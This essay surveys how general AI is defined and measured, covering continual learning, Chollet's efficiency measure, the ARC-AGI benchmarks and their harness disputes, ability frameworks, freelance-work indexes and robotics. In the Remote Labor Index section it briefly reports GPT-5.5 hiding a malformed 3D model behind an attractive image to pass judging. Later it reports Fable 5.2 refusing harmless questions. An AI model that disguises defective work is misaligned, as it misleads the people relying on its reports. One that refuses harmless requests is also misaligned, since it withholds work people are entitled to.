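A language model usually loses what it learned in context when the session ends. An engineer might spend an afternoon teaching a model the odd conventions of her company's software, and by evening it may follow them perfectly. If she opens a new session the next morning, the model has the same parameters as before and retains nothing from the lesson. Continual learning would solve this problem by letting a model keep what it learns after training and build on it across separate uses.

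The usual remedy is to have the harness store notes and put them back into the model's input later. This works well for facts and preferences, such as a file's name or a report's format. It works less well for skills, which are hard to write down, and the model has to reread the notes every time. In Claude's protein project, about two-thirds of the guidance covered practical matters such as pacing the budget, supervising other agents and checking results. Anthropic revised those parts over a series of test runs until Claude could work reliably for a day or two, which preserved the lessons from the early runs in a document outside the model.

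Changing a network's parameters to teach it a new task can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network gets much worse at tasks it had already learned. A network uses the same parameters for many tasks, and training on a new one adjusts them to reduce errors on that task alone. Performance on the others can therefore fall unless engineers mix in old examples, which becomes expensive as the number of tasks grows. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics reduced Qwen's score for using software tools from 30.9 to 4.1 percent, and its score on one set of science questions from 42.2 percent to zero.

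The score of zero is probably misleading. The same model's score on a harder science test rose from 42.4 to 56.1 percent, so it is very unlikely to have lost its knowledge of science. It may have stopped giving answers in the form the first test required, or run out of space while reasoning, because that test allowed much shorter responses. Either problem would make the model as unhelpful to a user as lost knowledge would, but should be easier to correct.

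Researchers have made some progress in reducing forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues tested a model that has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any given word. They taught it new facts by updating only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they updated all the parameters of an ordinary model.

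In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found a way for a model to retain what it learns in context. They showed a worked example to one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which did not see the example, to match the first copy's predictions. The trained model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning had failed to achieve.

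These experiments covered a few skills or a limited set of facts, whereas a person at work may learn new things every day for years. It is also hard to say how far the models lag behind people. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning, which they treat as separate from memory because a system can learn something quickly and still fail to retain it.

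## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, is the best-known attempt to measure learning itself. Chollet argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with its formula for scoring chess positions, or by giving it far more practice than any person could get, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo.

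### Chollet's measure

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

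Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the system practised on. If the system can pass with answers it memorised during practice, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Prior knowledge is whatever the system already contains that helps with the task, and experience is the useful new information it takes in while learning.

Suppose two machines reach the same skill on the same task. Both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 9 units of experience and the second needs only 1. If skill and difficulty both equal 1, the first machine scores 1/10 on Chollet's measure and the second scores 1/2. If the second machine's designers had built in 8 more units of knowledge, it would also have scored 1/10. Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent on what it achieves, regardless of how much knowledge its designers built in. Nobody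 can calculate either measure exactly.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, includes the objection that the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad to reduce to efficient learning, even though efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The objection seems right, since a retired judge may be slow to learn a new card game and still reason very well about a contract. But the 2016 task force expected general AI to learn interactively from experience, and Chollet's definition at least suggests how to test for that.

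### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published a test with his paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is the smallest example from one of the public puzzles, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

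```
. . . . . .          . . . . . .
. . G . . .          . . G . . .
. G . G . .    →     . G Y G . .
. . G . G .          . . G Y G .
. . . G . .          . . . G . .
. . . . . .          . . . . . .
```

A good rule for this puzzle is that yellow fills any black area that a green line completely surrounds, and that green cells touching only at their corners count as an unbroken line. A line with a gap surrounds nothing, so the area beside it stays black. A simpler rule, that a black cell turns yellow when it has green cells on all four sides, works here but fails on the puzzle's larger examples, where yellow fills areas several cells across. The solver then has to draw the complete answer for a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

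The puzzle requires the idea of inside and outside, but no language or facts about the world. That idea is part of what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, shapes, movement and purpose that people have from early childhood. Chollet limited the puzzles to core knowledge so that people and machines would start with roughly the same knowledge.

In 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that maintains the tests and runs competitions on them. The second version of the tests, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several steps, and puzzles in which shapes act as symbols. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle from the first version and about 300 for one from the second. The foundation tried the second version's puzzles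 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure all of them were solvable.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, where the player has to discover how to move, which things are dangerous and where to go. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The earlier versions supplied all the evidence in advance, but here the player has to look for it, decide what the goal is and plan how to reach it.

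### Human baselines and the scoring of actions

To calibrate the third version, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, seeing it for the first time, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that a few people solved each game, not that an ordinary person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

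The scoring compares the number of actions a machine uses on each level with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. If $h$ is the baseline and $a$ is the machine's count, the score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for machines that do much better than the baseline. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio penalises a machine that simply tries everything. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A machine that matches people on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. If it uses twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10 percent.

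Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a machine can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The action count is a fair measure of the experience in Chollet's formula. The test does not measure prior knowledge, but relies on the games being too unfamiliar for it to help much.

### The course of scores

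The first version lasted about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and ordinary language models did worse. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists a score of 5 percent for GPT-4o on hidden puzzles. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, in which a network keeps training on each puzzle's examples before answering.

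The larger change came that December with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7 percent of the hidden puzzles at the lower of two levels of computing power and 87.5 percent at the higher. AI systems reached high scores on the second version of the test much faster. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 percent under tight limits on computing, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 percent.

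Most scores on the third version were close to zero at first. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a small specialised network, which learned which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58 percent on hidden games during a preview in 2025. The full launch used different games, and the leading general models all scored below 1 percent. They had made no progress by May, when ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but scores then rose very quickly.

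| Date (2026) | Model | Score on version 3 (%) | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | Standard |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | Not named |
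| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | Not named |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7 | Not named |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1 | Not named |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0 | Not named |

The two harnesses differ in how much a model can remember during a game. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its score of 99.95 percent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so the other newer scores above 97 percent probably come from that kind of harness too. If so, the fair comparison is with Astra's 99.9 percent, not its 62.7 percent.

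A model that does well on the second version can still do poorly on the third. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on the second version and 2.55 percent on the third. Exploring an unknown game apparently requires something that solving a fully specified puzzle does not, though it is less clear what. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. People see a picture, whereas a model usually receives each screen as 4,096 numbers and has to find the objects in them. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, because some models have solved games in this format with a suitable harness.

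### Whether memory belongs to the system tested

When the foundation launched the third version, it refused to count any score achieved with a harness built to help with its games, arguing that a future AGI would not need such help. Its experience with early testers supports this policy. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while working with three public games. The harness raised the model's score from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at zero on yet another. When a harness includes hand-picked strategies or tools, the score partly reflects the ingenuity of the people who built it.

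The official test harness also affected scores, as OpenAI found when it examined the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a reasoning model writes before it replies. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI then switched to two settings from its own products, one that kept the private reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

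Chollet largely accepted the criticism. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

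This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a general memory setting contains no information about the games, and the human testers kept their memories between moves. A person who forgot the reason for each move right after making it would also play badly. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system also supports this. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but a low score in it can mean either that a model learns poorly or that the harness did not preserve what it learned.

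In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. The Standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserved its private reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on hidden games at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
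|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The most surprising figure is the 96.7 percent that Astra scored with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than the same model scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, and concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. That is correct for Astra on these games, but the article's headline goes too far. The adapter contains no game rules and does not choose moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent with very similar memory settings in OpenAI's experiment, though on the public games. The model must first be able to work out a game, and the harness then affects how much of that work it keeps.

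With reasoning off, there should also have been no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. If so, the difference between 35.2 and 96.7 percent must come mostly from a better record of the game so far. The score also does not prove that Astra played without reasoning, because a model can reason in its visible replies. This might explain why the no-reasoning setting scored higher than the low-reasoning setting in the Standard harness. Reasoning in the replies remains available on the next turn, while the small amount of private reasoning at the low setting is lost after each move. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

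Results with Claude Opus 5 also suggest that a lack of memory and tools had been holding models back. TNW reports that the model went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with a harness that developers use for ordinary software agents. Neither result is an official ARC Prize score. A harness that lets a model write and run programs also gives it much more than memory, while the human testers did not even have a notepad. In one such harness, Astra built a maze solver and then added separate programs for combat and patrols.

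### Training for the format and the use of hidden games

A more serious objection to all three versions is that developers can train for the type of test without seeing the test itself. They can ask a model to invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions that a program confirms as correct. After enough rounds, a new puzzle may resemble something from training so closely that the model has little left to learn. Chollet's formula would then count most of the model's skill as prior knowledge.

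The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much they helped. On the third version, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible reason for Opus 5's sudden improvement. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

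ARC Prize's main defence is to keep most of the tasks hidden. Of the 135 games, it has made 25 public, uses 55 to test commercial models and reserves 55 for its competition. Hidden tasks reveal some kinds of overfitting. When ARC Prize retested systems on new hidden puzzles, the 2020 competition winner's score fell from 39 to 17 percent, while a later system by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt went from 42 to 43 percent. The foundation also designed the hidden games of the third version to work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public games should not be enough to do well on the hidden ones.

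Hidden games rule out memorised solutions much better than they rule out practice on similar games. A developer could invent a million games with keys, levels and unstated goals, and training a model on them might make it very good at exploring new ones. Human testers have also learned from other games, though from far fewer. A model that wins hidden games with unfamiliar rules has still generalised to some extent, but it is unclear how much. The hidden games also pass through the AI companies' servers during a test. ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time, which is why it calls that set "semi-private".

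ARC Prize tracks the gap between scores on public and hidden games to detect leaks. Its launch paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder, which makes the check less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones in the official harness, which fits the launch paper better.

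### What a near-perfect score means to ARC Prize

Using the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human parity by this measure. The organisation had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it acknowledged that this was not true of the leading models. Once a model had worked out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game that a human tester attempted.

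ARC Prize called the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", although others did. At the launch, ARC Prize had warned that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are short and predictable, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most real problems. A new employee may spend months learning what a job requires, while colleagues disagree about the goals and mistakes have lasting consequences. A model only has to remember what it learns in an ARC game until the game ends, so the test does not measure continual learning.

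ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No benchmark could cover every skill, so the organisation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and designs a new version of its benchmark when machines catch up. Its next tests may involve open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Under this approach, passing any one version cannot prove that a machine is AGI, although failing a task that people find easy can be strong evidence that it is not.

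## Comparing AI with the range of human abilities and jobs

The Lords committee's definition of general AI requires a machine to have all of a person's intellectual capacities. Researchers have tried to test for this either by dividing human intelligence into separate abilities and testing a machine on each, or by giving a machine work that people do for a living and asking whether a client or employer would accept the result.

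### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at remembering stories also tend to be good at remembering lists of words, for example, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory groups narrow abilities like these under broad ones, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

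Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total, and scored two OpenAI models.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4, 2023 (%) | GPT-5, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
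| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
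| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher, and about two-thirds of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which is tested with questions about earlier sessions, such as how the user's draft novel ended yesterday. A language model normally keeps nothing from one session to the next. Both models also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which counts for 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval. One of the test questions is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

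These scores describe models from 2025, and some are probably out of date. GPT-5, for instance, scored zero on adaptation, which requires working out a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", but later models have learned entire ARC games from comparable feedback. Anyone can test a system on the framework's tasks and publish a total, but scores can vary between graders because the framework lists tasks without fixing the questions.

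### Google DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts of this kind do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The second criticism applies to the total score used by Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe 100 percent as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which many well-educated adults have not done.

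The Google DeepMind framework also has ten parts, which Burnell and colleagues call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. General knowledge counts as a kind of memory. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed throughout, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

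The procedure has three steps. Evaluators first test the system on a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a specific ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten numbers.

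Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. They think one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

Most people would not beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. The true share is larger because human abilities tend to go together. The Lords committee's definition has a similar problem. Every healthy adult has all the human intellectual capacities to some degree, and the committee did not say how much of each a machine would need.

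Burnell and colleagues have not yet used the framework to score a real system, because they found too few good tests of attention, metacognition and social cognition. The three profiles they present are hypothetical.

### Whether tests for people work on machines

A common objection to both frameworks is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats a task as a measuring instrument and an ability as a construct, something that psychologists infer from results. A short memory test is useful because people who do well on it also tend to do well on many tasks they were not tested on. That pattern was found in humans and need not hold for machines. Repeating 20 digits is hard for a person, but a language model has the digits in its input and can copy them. Its perfect score would be little evidence that it could keep track of a complicated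 plan.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They also recommend rewording questions to catch models that have trained on very similar ones. They do not accept success on one dataset as proof that a system has mastered the task. Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework describes what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They leave out the distinction between short-term and long-term memory because it describes the human brain, and ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that researchers still need to learn how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

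The two groups could therefore disagree about the memory score of zero. If a harness saves notes and uses them to look up the name of the person the user met yesterday, Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole and could give it credit. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that searching stored documents cannot replace memory that learns from experience, and that very long inputs become impractical for work that builds up over weeks.

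Both replies deal fairly well with memorised answers and with differences in how minds work, but they do not solve the problem of inferring one ability from another. An examiner who sees a student solve a calculus problem can safely assume that the student can count the chairs in the room, but the same assumption about a machine may be wrong.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of assumption with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and questions within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had answered its first question correctly. They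 also selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong during development, so the results do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the kinds people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the tasks models did worst on. This supports the objection about inference, because a person's idea of a hard question is evidently a poor guide to what a model will find hard.

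On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly. The human testers, who answered just the first question of each family and could use only pen and paper, got 90.8 percent right. By this measure, the best models were more accurate than the average tester, even on questions chosen partly because models had got them wrong.

Kelly and colleagues focused more on consistency, estimating how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered each of the four questions four times, for 16 answers in all. The five best models averaged 86 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent. If a model that was right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61 percent of the time. The leading models did better than that because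 their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but the models made very few mistakes on the other three.

This matters to a company that wants software to read thousands of labels without supervision, but it does not show that the models are less consistent than people. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer 16 times. A person who was right 90.8 percent of the time and made mistakes at random would get all 16 right only about one time in five. People's mistakes are probably not random either, so how often they would get all 16 right is unknown.

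Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73 percent of them to errors in visual perception. Common errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects, especially when some were partly hidden. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, because reasoning does little to correct a misread picture. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones.

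An earlier test of vision found a much larger gap between people and models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1 percent on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, gave 9 correct answers out of 85. Newer models may well do better, since GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score on the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* was 90.2 percent.

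### Freelance projects

The second approach compares AI with the jobs people do and needs no theory of mental abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields.

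*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this range with 240 freelance projects, most of which professionals had already completed for clients. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, music, games and data analysis. They took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, although half cost $200 or less.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and the files the professional worked from, such as photographs or a voice recording, and produces its own version of the work. Three human judges independently compare it with the professional's version. They consider whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's does. The majority decides. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects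 that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects against detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Their judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

| Date | Best agent or model | Automation rate (%) |
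|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

Many of the early failures were crude. Nearly 18 percent of the submissions had corrupted files, and one agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. By July the mistakes were often subtler. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than the ones earlier models made, but the prongs holding the stone were not up to a professional standard.

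Some of the improvement came from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Better models also made a large difference. Under the July conditions, Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of the projects and Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for that model and 17.9 percent for its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1.

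The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed far too many projects by the newest ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 hid a malformed 3D model of a bathroom behind an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge can discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and AI agents were still weak at using that kind of software.

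The index compares one AI system with a large group of specialists, so 41.3 percent does not mean 41.3 percent of one person's abilities. No freelancer could complete all 240 projects, because they come from 23 categories of work and a composer, for example, usually cannot draw floor plans. Fable 5.2 can probably complete more of the projects than any individual could. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction between "human-level AI", which they try to measure, and "economy-level AI", which would have to match everyone's specialised skills.

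But finishing projects is only part of a job. The index leaves out teamwork and any project that requires contact with the client, so it excludes tutoring and project management. It also favours work that judges can assess by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham point out that each brief contains all the necessary information, whereas an office worker often has to find out what a manager wants and which of several old files is the right one. They expect that if AI scores highly, people will delegate more tasks to it and spend more time planning and checking, but most of the jobs will still exist.

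Burnham's employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather context for itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested, including these two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

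### Why one score can mislead

AI researchers often call the abilities of current models "jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems easier. In November 2026 Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while Claude Fable 5.2 got only 62.4 percent of the visual families in *Humanity's First Exam* consistently right. A total or average score does not show such differences.

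Hendrycks and colleagues, who published a total score across ten abilities, warn that such a total can be misleading. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90 percent, while a system with 8 out of 10 on every ability would score 80 percent. The first would be a poor private tutor because it could not remember the pupil or their mistakes from one week to the next. The second could do the job, despite being weaker in nearly every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

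Models ranked by a single score can also rank differently on other tasks. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 20.8 percent. But on the consistency measure of *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent. Some of Fable's failures there were refusals to answer harmless questions, but counting every refusal and technical failure as correct would raise its score only to 76.9 percent.

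Even the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it, so the model still has to be tested on that particular job. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on longer freelance projects than on shorter ones. They could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and testing a fast-moving game, which a skilled professional can do fairly quickly.

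### Robots and physical work

Definitions of general AI differ on whether a machine must do physical work. The Lords committee asked only for intellectual capacities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a mind regardless of how good its motors and sensors are. This seems reasonable, since a paralysed person is no less intelligent because they can't lift a box. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their "generation" category, but do not yet cover touch in any detail. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition is more demanding, because it requires machines to be usable in running a mine or a factory.

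Physical work matters more when the definition is based on jobs. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, and that these tasks take up 34 percent of working hours. An AI that could do every desk job but nothing physical would therefore be unable to do at least a third of all work. It might still meet a definition that requires AI to do most economically valuable work, but not one that requires it to do all of it.

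The estimate of three-quarters can make robots seem more capable than they are, because they can do most of these tasks only in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work suit robots best, while they can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even in highly controlled settings. The estimate also covers robots as a group, and individual robots can still be narrow. A warehouse robot that cannot drive a van, for example, is narrow in the same way as a chess program that cannot play Go.

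Cost is a much bigger obstacle. Anthropic found that robots were cheap enough to compete with human workers on only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if prices kept falling at their past rate. Forecasts also show a gap between what machines can do and what employers would pay for. In a survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines.

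General models are starting to control robots as well, at least in simulation. On RoboDojo Sim, a test Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A real robot also has to handle worn parts, slippery objects and people who get in the way.

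## General AI in laws and strategies since 2018

Since 2018, American, British and European officials have mostly stopped asking how closely a machine resembles a person. Many now use a third category, general-purpose AI, for models that can competently do many different tasks. A language model that drafts letters, translates and writes code belongs in this category even if a professional would do all three better. Comparing an AI system with people requires private tests, a large sample of volunteers and agreement on which abilities count, and officials need a simpler way to decide whether a company must follow a rule.

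| | Narrow AI | General-purpose AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One or a few | Many | A broad range of mental tasks, or all of them |
| Comparison with people | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Learning new things after training | Not needed | Not needed | Expected in the 2016 plan |
| Example | A chess engine | A large language model | Disputed |

The phrase "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is older than this meaning. The 2016 plan used it as the heading above the definition of general AI, and the two terms meant the same thing there.

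### The American research plan after 2016

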